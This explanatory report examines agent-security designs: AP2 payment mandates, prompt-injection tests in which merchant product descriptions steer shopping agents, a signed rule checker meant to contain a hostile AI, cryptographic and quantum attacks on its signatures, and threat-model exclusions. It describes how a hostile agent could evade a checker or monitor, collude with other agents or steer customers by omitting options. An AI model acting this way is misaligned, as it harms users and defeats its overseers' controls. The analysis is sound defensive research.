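Zhou also chose both the requirements and the attacks, so the claim that all three are necessary and sufficient applies only to this list. The list omits an agent that misunderstands its user and misuses a tool it is allowed to have. The paper isn't entirely consistent about the list. One table assigns the two traced attacks to the ledger, but a later passage says they require a check on the model.

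Zhou wrote small automated tests for the first nine attacks, and says that these check the algorithms, not resistance to real attackers. A more realistic test used five agents built on Claude models. The system caught all seven attacks in that test and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. However, none of the seven was a prompt injection, and the system caught one of them through a replay after the agents had finished, which doesn't fit the paper's description of detection as "real-time".

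### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed permissions to shopping. Google released the first version in 2025. According to AP2's website, working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, will standardise the protocol further.

Suppose the hospital asks an agent to buy 20 thermometers. AP2 calls its signed permissions mandates. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe a purchase with the buyer present, which would go roughly like this:

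1. The agent chooses the thermometers, and the merchant signs the final checkout, including the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which will show the merchant that the buyer approved the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which will show the same to the companies handling the payment. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows the buyer the content and obtains approval, and the mandates receive their signatures.
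4. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token limited to this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then sends the token to its payment processor.

The shared hash stops a thief from using a signed Payment Mandate for a different purchase. The AP2 specification also forbids using a language model for the trusted surface, so an instruction hidden in a product page can't directly reprogram the confirmation screen.

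A second mode, added in April 2026, lets the agent make purchases while the buyer is away. The buyer first signs "open" mandates that contain the agent's public key and set limits, such as a maximum of $400 and two permitted suppliers. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its private key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase, which the merchant and payment companies check against the limits. This is another form of shrinking permission, starting with the buyer.

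### Forty-eight threats to AP2

Aviv and colleagues used the layered MAESTRO framework to build a threat model of the April version. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping receipts, and identified five ways to arrange the software. In one arrangement, the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server, so an attacker who takes over that server can influence both sides of the sale.

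The researchers identified 48 threats and grouped them by the part of the protocol that fails first. For each threat, they recorded who attacks, at which point in the system, with what access and for what purpose. They considered four kinds of attacker, including dishonest buyers and merchants, and eleven points of attack. They assumed that the cryptography was sound and that developers had implemented AP2's cryptographic rules correctly.

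To see whether another method would find the same threats, they ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply the STRIDE checklist. Run once for each of the five arrangements, it generated 124 threat scenarios. Another language model then judged how well these covered the 48 threats.

| What fails first | Threats | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the mandate: someone steers what the agent writes in it | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
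| The authority behind a signature: the wrong party gets the credit or blame | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The software and services that the agent trusts | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The link between an approval and the conditions at the time | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The evidence of who was responsible | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **48** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

STRIDE-GPT at least partly covered 32 of the 48 threats. It did worst on threats involving missing evidence, such as when a marketplace signs for a sale but the records don't name the seller.

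This comparison is useful but uncertain. Aviv and colleagues checked the 32 matches by hand and downgraded one from full to partial, but they didn't recheck the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside specialists confirmed that those 16 were genuine and separate threats, but not that STRIDE-GPT had missed them, so the true coverage could be higher. A second run might also have found different threats.

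All 124 scenarios matched an entry in the list of 48, which suggests that the list has no obvious gaps. But STRIDE-GPT worked from the same description of AP2's phases and security properties, so both methods could have missed a threat that the description left out.

The researchers also scored each threat by combining a standard severity rating with a rating of how much using agents makes it worse. Eight threats reached the "high" band in at least one arrangement. Eight independent raters applied the same rules to 25 of the threats and reproduced the original band 92.5% of the time. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the scores predict losses.

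No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so Aviv and colleagues built their own to demonstrate the eight threats. In one demonstration, a buyer wanted to spend at most $50 on a camera. The seller's terms and price quote led the agent to request authority to spend up to $80, with no restriction on who could receive the money. The buyer saw an explanation that made this sound routine and approved it, and every signature was valid. The researchers propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any amount above the buyer's stated limit.

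### Valid signatures on unintended purchases

The camera purchase shows a limit that AP2 shares with Zhou's certificates and the capability tokens. A valid signature can show that someone authorised a request, but not that the agent understood the user or was free of injected instructions when it prepared the request. If the hospital's agent follows an instruction hidden in a referral, it still has the right tools and a valid certificate, and the ledger will hold a correctly signed record of the result.

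AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. However, Louck, Dvir and Stulman's *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the buyer present sets no such limits, so a developer who starts from that sample has to add them.

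Louck and colleagues tested what a dishonest merchant could achieve through product descriptions alone. On small Gemini models associated with AP2's samples, instructions to look up another customer's payment details succeeded 90% of the time, and instructions to change the cart succeeded 56% of the time. Other descriptions contained no instructions, only a false claim, for example about which products were in stock, that made a more expensive item look like the sensible choice. These succeeded 73% of the time on the Gemini models but only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company. The researchers had refined the wording of the attacks against undefended agents, so the rates reflect what a prepared attacker could achieve.

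Their defence compares the cart with what the merchant displayed, and prevents the agent from choosing whose payment details to look up. It blocked the attacks that left a mismatch, without false alarms. The false claims leave no mismatch, because the buyer's agent chooses a real product at its listed price. For these, Louck and colleagues can only have the agent ask the buyer before it picks the more expensive of two suitable products, and if the buyer has set a budget, the agent doesn't ask. With a budget of $400, a merchant could steer the hospital from thermometers costing $250 to a set costing $390, and nobody would be warned.

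## A signed rule checker meant to hold against any AI

An agent with valid permissions can still give a harmful command, so a designer may want to check the command itself before it takes effect. Wang, Liang and colleagues propose a rule checker to do this in *Governable AI* (2025). The checker is meant for AI systems that control things such as cars and weapons, and they claim it is provably safe even against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions.

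Wang and colleagues consider three threats: the AI may give an unsafe command by mistake, give one because someone has manipulated it, or try to disable the safety mechanism. In the worst case, it aims to cause a catastrophe and knows the source code and every vulnerability of every component. They argue that better training can make unsafe commands rarer but can't rule them out. They also consider human supervisors too slow, since a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to react, and a processor core can execute hundreds of millions of instructions in that time.

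### How the design works

In their main example, an AI drives a car. The AI runs on one computer, while a separate computer, the controller, connects to the sensors, steering and brakes. The AI can only send commands to the rule checker, which runs on the controller. For each command, the following happens:

1. The AI sends the command, such as "turn the wheel 40 degrees".
2. The checker reads the car's state, such as its speed, from the sensors.
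3. It applies the rules. One rule, for example, sets a maximum steering angle that depends on the speed.
4. If the command satisfies the rules, the checker passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes a safe alternative, such as the maximum angle, or rejects the command and may ask the AI to try again.

The rules are stored separately from the checker's code, and transport specialists write them in something close to ordinary language. The specialists can therefore change a speed limit, for example, without asking engineers to change the software. An interpreter inside the checker translates the rules into formal logic. Each rule must give a definite result, with no randomness.

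Someone must sign the rules before the checker will load them. The signer uses a computer that stays offline and is switched off when not in use. A chip in a USB device generates the private key and never releases it. The computer hashes the rules, the chip signs the hash, and someone copies the rules and signature to the car. The checker then verifies the signature with its built-in public key and checks the version number. The design can require several signatures, such as three from five officials.

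Engineers sign the checker's own code in the same way on a second offline computer. When the controller starts, a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip described earlier, helps it check each layer of software before the next one loads.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype from standard Linux tools. Linux would not run the checker after they altered its file, and it would not open the rules after they altered them. It also blocked another program on the controller from opening the port that leads to the car's controls.

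Each of these tests covers one simple attack. In the last one, the sample code recognises the port by its file name, so an attacker with administrator rights on the controller could probably open the same device under another name.

### What the proof establishes

The argument rests on three stated assumptions:

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI can attack only through software and networks, so it can't, for example, use a robot to rewire the controller.
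- Humans can write rules that cover foreseeable risks and are sufficient if something enforces them fully.

Wang and colleagues add three premises about cryptography. Each public key matches exactly one private key, verifying a signature recovers the data that someone signed, and two different inputs never have the same hash. They also assume that the checker's code does exactly what the rules prescribe. In words, the proof then runs as follows:

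1. If a file's signature verifies, the file is identical to the one that the signer approved.
2. The controller loads the checker only if its signature verifies, so the approved checker is running.
3. The checker loads the rules only if their signature verifies, so it is using the approved rules.
4. The checker therefore corrects every command as the approved rules require.
5. By the third assumption, every corrected command is acceptable.

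The first four steps show that the approved rules run unchanged. They would hold equally well if the officials had signed a rule that let every command through, including a command from the AI to drive the car into a wall. The claim that commands are acceptable appears only in the fifth step, where it follows directly from the assumption about the rules.

Written as a formula, that assumption is:

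∃ qr ∈ R, ∀ c ∈ C, ∀ s ∈ S: rectify(c, qr, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s)

Here qr is a set of rules, c is a command, s is the state of the car, and "rectify" is the checker's correction. The formula means that some set of rules would make every possible command acceptable in every possible state. This is a much stronger claim than the version in words, which covers only foreseeable risks and relies on people to update the rules. The proof then treats these rules as the ones the officials signed, but the formula means only that such rules exist, and they could exist without anyone having found them.

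Wang and colleagues say that the completeness of the rules is outside their paper's scope. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means they prove that the rules will be enforced, under certain conditions, and assume that enforcing them is safe.

The cryptographic premises also need some repair. Two of the signature schemes that the paper names, Ed25519 and ECDSA, don't recover the signed data, because their verification only accepts or rejects a signature. Some different inputs must also share a hash, as explained earlier. A more careful proof would instead assume that nobody can feasibly forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. What is feasible depends on the adversary's algorithms and computing power. The existing proof avoids this question by considering only genuine signatures over the approved file.

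### What else has to be true

The proof treats s as the car's actual state, but the checker only has sensor readings. If a faulty sensor reports 30 km/h when the car is travelling at 120, the checker will correctly apply the rule for 30 and allow a dangerously sharp turn. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) describe a real failure of this kind in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both disasters depended partly on how control software behaved when its sensor readings didn't match the aircraft's actual flight.

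Some rules also need more than a measurement. One example from Wang and colleagues is a rule to slow down or brake for an obstacle. Radar can measure the distance to an object, but telling a child from a plastic bag usually takes a trained model. A checker that relied on such a model would no longer be simple, and could make the same mistakes it was supposed to catch.

The checker's code must be free of errors. Wang and colleagues think engineers can ensure this by testing the code exhaustively or verifying it mathematically, because it is short and has a limited range of inputs. They suggest starting from existing rule engines, such as CLIPS, which NASA developed. But a general-purpose engine contains far more code than a few comparisons of speed and angle. The interpreter could also introduce errors. If it misreads the word "unless", for example, the car will follow a different rule from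 the one the officials signed.

The operating system is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues argue that trusted start-up protects it, because the controller loads only approved software. But a start-up check, like the launch measurements described earlier, can't reveal a later takeover. The adversary they assume knows every bug in the approved software and can always send the controller commands, so one malformed command could be enough to take it over. A much smaller operating system and a rigid command format would reduce this risk, but the prototype runs on Linux.

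A checker can also miss harm that builds up over several commands. Wang and colleagues restrict its decisions to functions that don't change any stored state, which makes them easier to test. Suppose the hospital lets an AI control a painkiller pump, and the only rule is that no dose may exceed 5 mg. The AI could order 5 mg every minute, and each order would pass.

The hospital could fix this by including the total dose from the past 24 hours in the state that the checker reads. Something would then have to keep track of that total and protect it from tampering. Testing would also take more work, because 100 possible doses and 100 possible totals make 10,000 cases, and adding 100 possible heart rates makes a million. A computer can still test them all, but someone has to realise in advance that the total and the heart rate matter.

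Finally, rejecting a command isn't always safe. If a car is approaching a bend at 100 km/h, doing nothing may cause a crash, so a hostile AI could do harm by not steering. The proof counts silence as a command, so the rules must replace it with a safe action, such as a gradual stop in the lane.

### The route-planning experiment

To test the checker, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to plan routes across square grids in which some cells were roads and others were impassable. They made ten random grids of each size and tested the model ten times on each. With the checker on, any move onto an impassable cell triggered an error message, and the model tried again until it chose a permitted move.

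| Map | Success without the checker | Success with the checker and retries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The improvement on the largest maps is striking, but the checker both blocked forbidden moves and gave the model feedback and another chance, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Even these maps are small enough that a program picking permitted moves at random would eventually reach the destination.

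The checker also had a perfect map, so the experiment didn't test what happens when sensors are wrong.

Most importantly, GPT-4o-mini was trying to reach the destination. The results show that a checker can catch an AI's mistakes, which is useful, but they are not evidence about a hostile AI. A hostile AI would have no reason to keep choosing forbidden squares, and could instead drive in circles on permitted roads and never arrive, or look for a bug in the checker.

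### Is trying every key the only attack?

Wang and colleagues say that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They imagine giving each of the world's 8 billion people a computer with 128 cores, each of which tests 3 billion keys per second. Together, the computers would test about 3 × 10²¹ keys per second. An attacker would on average have to try half of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit keys, which would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

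This arithmetic is correct for guessing a random 256-bit key, but there is a much faster way to attack the signatures. In an elliptic-curve scheme such as ECDSA, the private key is a number d. The public key Q is a point on a curve, which the signer's software calculates by adding a fixed point G to itself d times. An attacker who knows G and Q can calculate many combinations of the two and look for a pair that gives the same point:

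aG + bQ = a′G + b′Q

Since Q = dG, the attacker can then solve for the private key:

d = (a − a′) / (b′ − b)

The division uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at the size of the group of points.

This is much faster than guessing because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two who share a birthday. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* that W operations produce about W²/2 pairs, and that each pair can reveal at most one possible key. With about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, an attacker therefore needs roughly 2¹²⁸ operations. This limit applies to "generic" attacks, which don't exploit special features of the curve.

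The imagined computers would need about 3.5 billion years for the attack if they performed one operation per clock cycle. That is around 10³⁸ times faster than the paper's estimate, but still far too slow to be practical. Each operation actually takes many cycles, so the attack would take even longer.

A similar attack on SHA-256, the hash function in the prototype, also takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. It would let an attacker prepare a harmless rule file and a harmful one with the same hash, get officials to sign the first, and then load the second. So neither attack is practical on ordinary computers, but the paper's reason for ruling them out is wrong.

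### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which calculates an elliptic-curve private key from the public key far faster than any known method on ordinary computers. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in 18 to 23 minutes. The estimate is for the curve that Bitcoin uses, but their method also works on other curves of this size. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) analyses the attack on P-256, a standardised curve, using software that checks mathematical proofs.

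Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits behind their estimate to avoid helping attackers. They published a zero-knowledge proof that they have circuits of the stated size and that these gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs. A separate paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), describes circuits that need almost the same number of logical qubits, which makes the estimate more credible.

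No existing quantum computer is close to being able to run this attack. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest comparable machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. The attack needs around 1,200 logical qubits, and experiments have demonstrated at most 96. But the requirements have been falling. A 2022 estimate was that breaking a key within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits. Guang and colleagues have since split the calculation into 102 shorter runs, the largest of which is a little over a quarter the size of the single run in an earlier design. Smaller runs can tolerate less reliable hardware, although the total work increases.

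Even a slow quantum computer would be enough to defeat the rule checker. The checker's public key stays the same for years, so an attacker could copy it and spend months calculating the private key. The attacker could then sign new rules that every car would accept. The USB chip wouldn't help, because the attacker would never need to touch it. Requiring three signatures would only triple the work. The paper's assumptions don't exclude this attack, since an AI could rent a quantum computer over a network.

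### Unproven mathematics and faulty software

Even on ordinary computers, nobody has proved that a faster attack is impossible. As Judson and Feigenbaum explain, cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme requires solving a certain mathematical problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard. They believe it is, because many people have tried to solve it efficiently and failed.

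This belief is reasonable, but an adversary of unlimited intelligence would find a fast algorithm if one existed, so security against it depends on there being none. Wang and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only while the cryptographic assumptions remain valid, but they also call their premises "axiomatic cryptographic theorems", which makes the premises sound more certain than they are. Judson and Feigenbaum warn about this effect, which they call a "pretense of formalism".

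AI has already started to contribute to this kind of research. In December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said AI companies had told them about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The government hasn't identified the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether they concern the mathematics or the software that implements it.

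Errors in software can make a sound scheme useless. For example, a bug could make a program accept an invalid signature, so an attacker wouldn't need to solve any hard problem. Judson and Feigenbaum cite research that found exploitable mistakes in how blockchain software used a standard technique for building proofs. They also describe attacks that recover secrets from how long a calculation takes.

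Random numbers are another weak point, because the USB chip uses them to generate its private key. Anyone who could predict them could work out the key, and the signers would have no easy way to notice because the signatures would look normal. Cryptographers widely believe that the NSA put a backdoor in a standard random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Replacing the signatures in time

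Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. In October 2026, NIST finalised its plan for the transition. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the most sensitive US federal systems, apart from national security systems, must use quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. It also reports that NIST will discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035.

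That may be too late for some devices. A car sold in 2027 could still be on the road in 2042. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports an NSA warning that the mechanism that verifies a device's built-in software can be difficult or impossible to replace once the device is in use. The rule checker depends on such a mechanism every time the controller starts.

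The move to post-quantum cryptography has been faster for encryption than for signatures. Coin Insider cites a Cloudflare figure that 73% of the human traffic reaching the internet company's network already uses post-quantum encryption. That protects messages from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't stop anyone from forging a rule file. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) says that MITRE found products lagging behind on signatures.

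The new methods also depend on unproven assumptions. In November 2026, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes one result as a method that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption. Nobody has demonstrated a practical attack, and outside reviewers consider the threat largely hypothetical for now.

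A new version of the rule checker could prepare for this with fairly little work. The prototype signs its files with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Hudson writes in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that OpenSSL has supported two post-quantum signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, since version 3.5. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well. Its signatures are large and slow to make, but this hardly matters for rules that officials update a few times a year.

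The checker could also require every file to be signed under both the old and the new scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. The USB chips and the controller's start-up hardware would need to support the new scheme too.

### Why a small checker is still attractive

These problems weaken the claim of provable safety, but there is a good argument for putting a small checker between an AI and the controls. Engineers can test a rule about steering angles and speeds on every possible combination of the two, whereas they can't test a language model on every possible prompt and don't understand its weights well enough to predict everything it will do. The checker also works the same way whether the AI is mistaken, manipulated or hostile.

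McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes a more general version of this argument. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever break a given rule. He therefore proposes that AI systems should only be able to request actions in a fixed format, and that a single gateway should check each request and carry out those it approves. The gateway then only has to check something specific about each request, such as whether this agent has permission to send an e-mail, and doesn't have to predict what the AI will do.

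McCann also explains why the gateway must cover every possible action. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act. If the agent takes 100 independent actions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will escape the monitor. A hostile agent could make escape much more likely by looking for the gap and using it first. A single gateway should leave no gap, provided the software has no other way to act.

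McCann works at a company called Mashin and has built a system on these principles, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach. But he acknowledges that a gateway will enforce even a bad policy, and that most existing agent software would need a redesign before it could use a gateway. Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent engineers from verifying particular programs, and moving the decision to a gateway doesn't make hard judgments easy.

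The approach therefore suits some systems much better than others. The hospital's pump accepts only a few kinds of command, the relevant quantities can be measured, and doctors already know the safe limits for many drugs. A checker could enforce those limits however the AI behaves, as long as the checker's software and sensors work. For the agent that answers e-mails, a checker could enforce the list of approved addresses. But checking whether a reply to an approved address reveals the wrong patient's diagnosis requires understanding the text, and the hospital would need another AI model or a person for that.

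## What threat models exclude by stated assumption

The safety proof for the rule checker depends on assumptions that Wang and colleagues state, including that nobody attacks the hardware and that the signed rules are good enough. Most of the designs discussed so far come with a similar list. A customer such as the hospital can use the list to see which threats it still has to handle, but a customer that combines several products has to read the list for each one.

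### Eleven scope statements

The table below compares what eleven papers, guides and product documents exclude. Most of them describe systems discussed earlier, and the rest came from a few searches, so the counts don't show how common an exclusion is in the field.

Five of the documents concern trusted execution environments (TEEs). *TEE.fail* (2025) is Intel's announcement about the physical attack of that name. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains how to run models in protected containers on a company's own servers. The other three are the papers on PAL\*M and TEE Anchor, and an account by Gu and colleagues, who don't work for NVIDIA, of the threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs.

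Sigstore's *Threat Model* and CoSAI's guide cover signing, and ZKPROV covers training data. The last three concern AI agents and other systems that give commands or advice: the rule checker, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, and a design for financial advice that *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) proposes.

"Out" means the document excludes the threat from its scope or guarantees, or assumes the threat won't occur. "In" means the document analyses the threat, whether or not it offers a good defence. A dash means the document's scope statement doesn't address the threat. An "authority" is anyone whose word a checker has to accept, such as a certificate issuer or dataset approver.

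| Document | Physical access | Side channels | Denial of service | Collusion | Dishonest authority | Broken cryptography | Corrupted or mistaken people | Application flaws | Quality of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, on TEE.fail | Out | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA, on containers | – | – | Out | – | – | – | – | Out | – |
| Gu and colleagues, on GPUs | Partly | In | Out | – | – | – | – | – | – |
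| Chantasantitam and colleagues, PAL\*M | Out | Out | Out | – | Out | – | – | – | – |
| Sakurai, TEE Anchor | Partly | – | – | – | Out | – | – | Out | – |
| Sigstore | – | – | In | In | In | – | Out | Out | Out |
| CoSAI | – | – | – | – | In | – | – | Out | Out |
| Namazi and colleagues, ZKPROV | – | – | – | – | Out | Out | – | – | – |
| *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | – | – | – | In | Out | Out | Out | – | – |
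| Wang and colleagues, rule checker | Out | – | – | – | – | Out | – | Out | Out |
| de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz | – | – | – | Out | – | Out | Partly | – | In |
| **Times excluded** | **3, and 2 partly** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **4** | **4** | **2, and 1 partly** | **5** | **3** |

Five of the eleven documents fully exclude application flaws, more than fully exclude any other threat. Five also exclude physical access, either fully or in part. NVIDIA's GPU threat model, for example, includes an attacker who taps the link to the processor or pulls the GPU out of its slot, but not one who opens the chip's package.

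Differences of one or two mean little in such a small sample, and some entries were judgment calls. Many of the dashes are also harmless, since a guide to signing files, for example, would rarely need to cover taps on a server's memory.

### Why designers exclude threats

Some threats have no practical defence. Encryption can't stop whoever runs a server from switching it off. NVIDIA warns that an operator can disrupt a workload by refusing to schedule it or by ending it.

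Intel's exclusion of memory taps has a similar basis. The attack exploits the deterministic memory encryption described earlier. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own account of the attack, explains that Intel adopted this method to increase the memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a software update to the processor can't fix the problem.

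Designers exclude other attacks because they look too difficult or expensive. Gu and colleagues note that opening a GPU's package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. Estimates of difficulty or cost can go out of date. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for tapping a server's memory at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

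Designers also leave threats to whoever seems better placed to handle them. In TEE Anchor, Sakurai makes the organisation that certifies a machine responsible for guarding it and buying it from a safe source. CoSAI leaves users to decide whose signatures to trust, and argues that this makes it easier to react when someone compromises part of the supply chain.

In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues treat side channels as a separate problem that other researchers have studied. One defence they mention is constant-time software, whose running time doesn't depend on the secrets it handles. But Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from constant-time software in an AMD confidential virtual machine by watching its memory traffic. This doesn't contradict PAL\*M's claims, because PAL\*M also excludes physical attacks, but a customer who adds the usual defence against side channels may still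 be exposed to them through a physical attack.

Other exclusions make a proof possible. An adversary with unlimited time could try every key, so Namazi and colleagues consider only adversaries whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a number that measures the strength of the cryptography. They then aim to show that the chance of a successful forgery, ν(n), is "negligible". This means that for every polynomial p,

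ν(n) < 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

A chance of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but a chance of 1/n² is not. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so a designer still has to work out how large n must be. At n = 20, a chance of 1/2ⁿ is about one in a million, so an attacker could succeed by trying a few million times.

Proofs about permissions also need a trusted starting point. The proof in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* assumes that no attacker controls the top-level certificate authority, because the paper's shrinking permissions would otherwise guarantee little. ZKPROV similarly assumes an honest authority.

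### How one product's exclusion becomes the customer's risk

Suppose an AI company lets a hospital run its model on the hospital's own servers. The company wants to keep its weights secret, so it follows NVIDIA's guide and releases the decryption key only after attestation. NVIDIA describes theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers, and its design treats the host's software and the cloud provider as untrusted.

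The design relies on reports from the server's processor. If that processor comes from Intel, the AI company also inherits Intel's exclusion of memory taps. NVIDIA lists application flaws, attacks on availability, and network and storage security as things its containers don't cover, but it doesn't list physical attacks. The hospital keeps the servers in its own building, and it is also the party the AI company wants protection from. A dishonest technician there could tap the memory, steal the processor's attestation key, and forge a report to obtain the weights.

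Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A program for using a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running without any protection.

In this example, Intel leaves physical security to whoever operates the server, and NVIDIA's guide says the AI company needn't trust that operator. Each document may be accurate about its own product, but neither provides a defence against the technician. The AI company would need another defence, such as allowing the model to run only on certified machines in a guarded data centre.

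Signing can leave a similar gap. Sigstore doesn't handle the takeover of a developer's account. It recommends that developers protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware key, but the login protocol can't check whether they do. If the hospital downloads a model signed through Sigstore, it relies on a precaution that neither it nor Sigstore can confirm. Sigstore's threat model also excludes the storage of signed files, so the hospital needs another way to tell whether someone has replaced the current model with an old one.

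The hospital could note in its register of assumptions who has agreed to handle each excluded threat. The hospital bears the risk of any threat that nobody has agreed to handle.

### Testing a threat model with FAIL

Exclusions are only useful if the rest of the threat model has clear limits. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, developed a way to check this for attacks on classifiers, such as programs that detect malware. FAIL stands for four aspects of an adversary's knowledge and power:

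- **Features:** which of the properties that the classifier examines can the adversary read?
- **Algorithm:** how much does the adversary know about the learning method and the finished model?
- **Instances:** which training examples does the adversary have?
- **Leverage:** which properties can the adversary change?

For each dimension, a reviewer asks whether the paper states the adversary's limits and answers "yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant". If the answer is "yes", the reviewer also asks whether the researchers tested their method along that dimension.

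RONI is a defence that discards any training example that noticeably worsens a classifier's performance. Its designers assumed that the attacker doesn't know the training set, but they didn't test RONI against attackers who know a lot in other respects. Suciu and colleagues showed why this gap matters by building an attack that gets past RONI without violating the assumption. Each poisoned example does little harm on its own, but together they make the classifier misjudge a chosen target.

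Assuming realistic limits on the adversary can also make an attack look less dangerous. When Suciu and colleagues tested an earlier attack with adversaries who had less knowledge and control, it was less effective than previous work had suggested.

The recent paper *Towards Selection as Power* is a useful test case because its threat model is unusually explicit. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Santander, worry about an agent that obeys every rule but controls which options people see. For example, a financial agent might recommend only permitted investments but steer a customer by leaving out the best one. In their design, a component outside the agent generates the options, and a governed procedure narrows them down.

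FAIL was made for classifiers, so applying it to this design takes some interpretation.

| Dimension | Does the threat model state a limit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Omitted | It doesn't specify which data about the customer or the options the agent can read |
| Algorithm | Yes | The agent knows the architecture, the rules and the selection mechanisms in full |
| Instances | Irrelevant | The design doesn't defend a training set |
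| Leverage | Yes | The agent can't change the rules, manipulate outside sources of randomness or break the cryptography |

The missing limit on features could affect the results. For example, an agent that knows a customer has just lost money could present a risky fund as a way to win it back, so a tester would need to know whether the agent has this information. Calling instances "irrelevant" is also debatable, because the agent can learn from earlier runs and the threat model doesn't limit the number of runs.

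The paper covers leverage well. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested attempts to manipulate scores, thresholds, framing, option order and randomness. They report that the agent couldn't guarantee a particular outcome, although selections still tended to concentrate on some options.

FAIL has a blind spot of its own, because it asks what one adversary knows and can change, and not which other parties the design trusts. The paper's four stated exclusions are:

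- collusion among several agents;
- compromise of outside systems or sources of randomness;
- failures of cryptography;
- corruption or manipulation of the person for whom the agent works.

The last exclusion, manipulation, is hard to apply because the design is meant to cover framing, in which the agent influences a person through the order of the options or the reasons it gives for them. If the agent puts its preferred fund first, that is clearly framing. If it gives a misleading reason for choosing the fund, a critic could call that framing, while a defender of the design could call it manipulation. Listing examples on each side of the line could settle this.

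Excluding collusion from the threat model could matter just as much in practice. If a bank used one agent to propose options and another to review the reasons for them, the two might regain by colluding the influence that the design takes away from each.

### Precise claims and broad headlines

A security claim needs limits before anyone can test it. The TEE.fail attack, for example, refuted the claim that customers can trust attestation from a machine in anyone's hands, but not the narrower claim that Intel's hardware protects them from someone who only has remote access. This distinction also made it clearer what to fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, after the disclosure, some services began checking whether a machine was in a secure location.

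A designer can sometimes analyse a threat instead of excluding it. Sigstore lists what an attacker would gain by compromising each part of its system. An attacker who controlled the server that issues certificates could sign software in anyone's name, but a public log would still record the certificates, and the holders of Sigstore's root keys could withdraw trust from the server. This analysis tells users more than a statement that the server is trusted.

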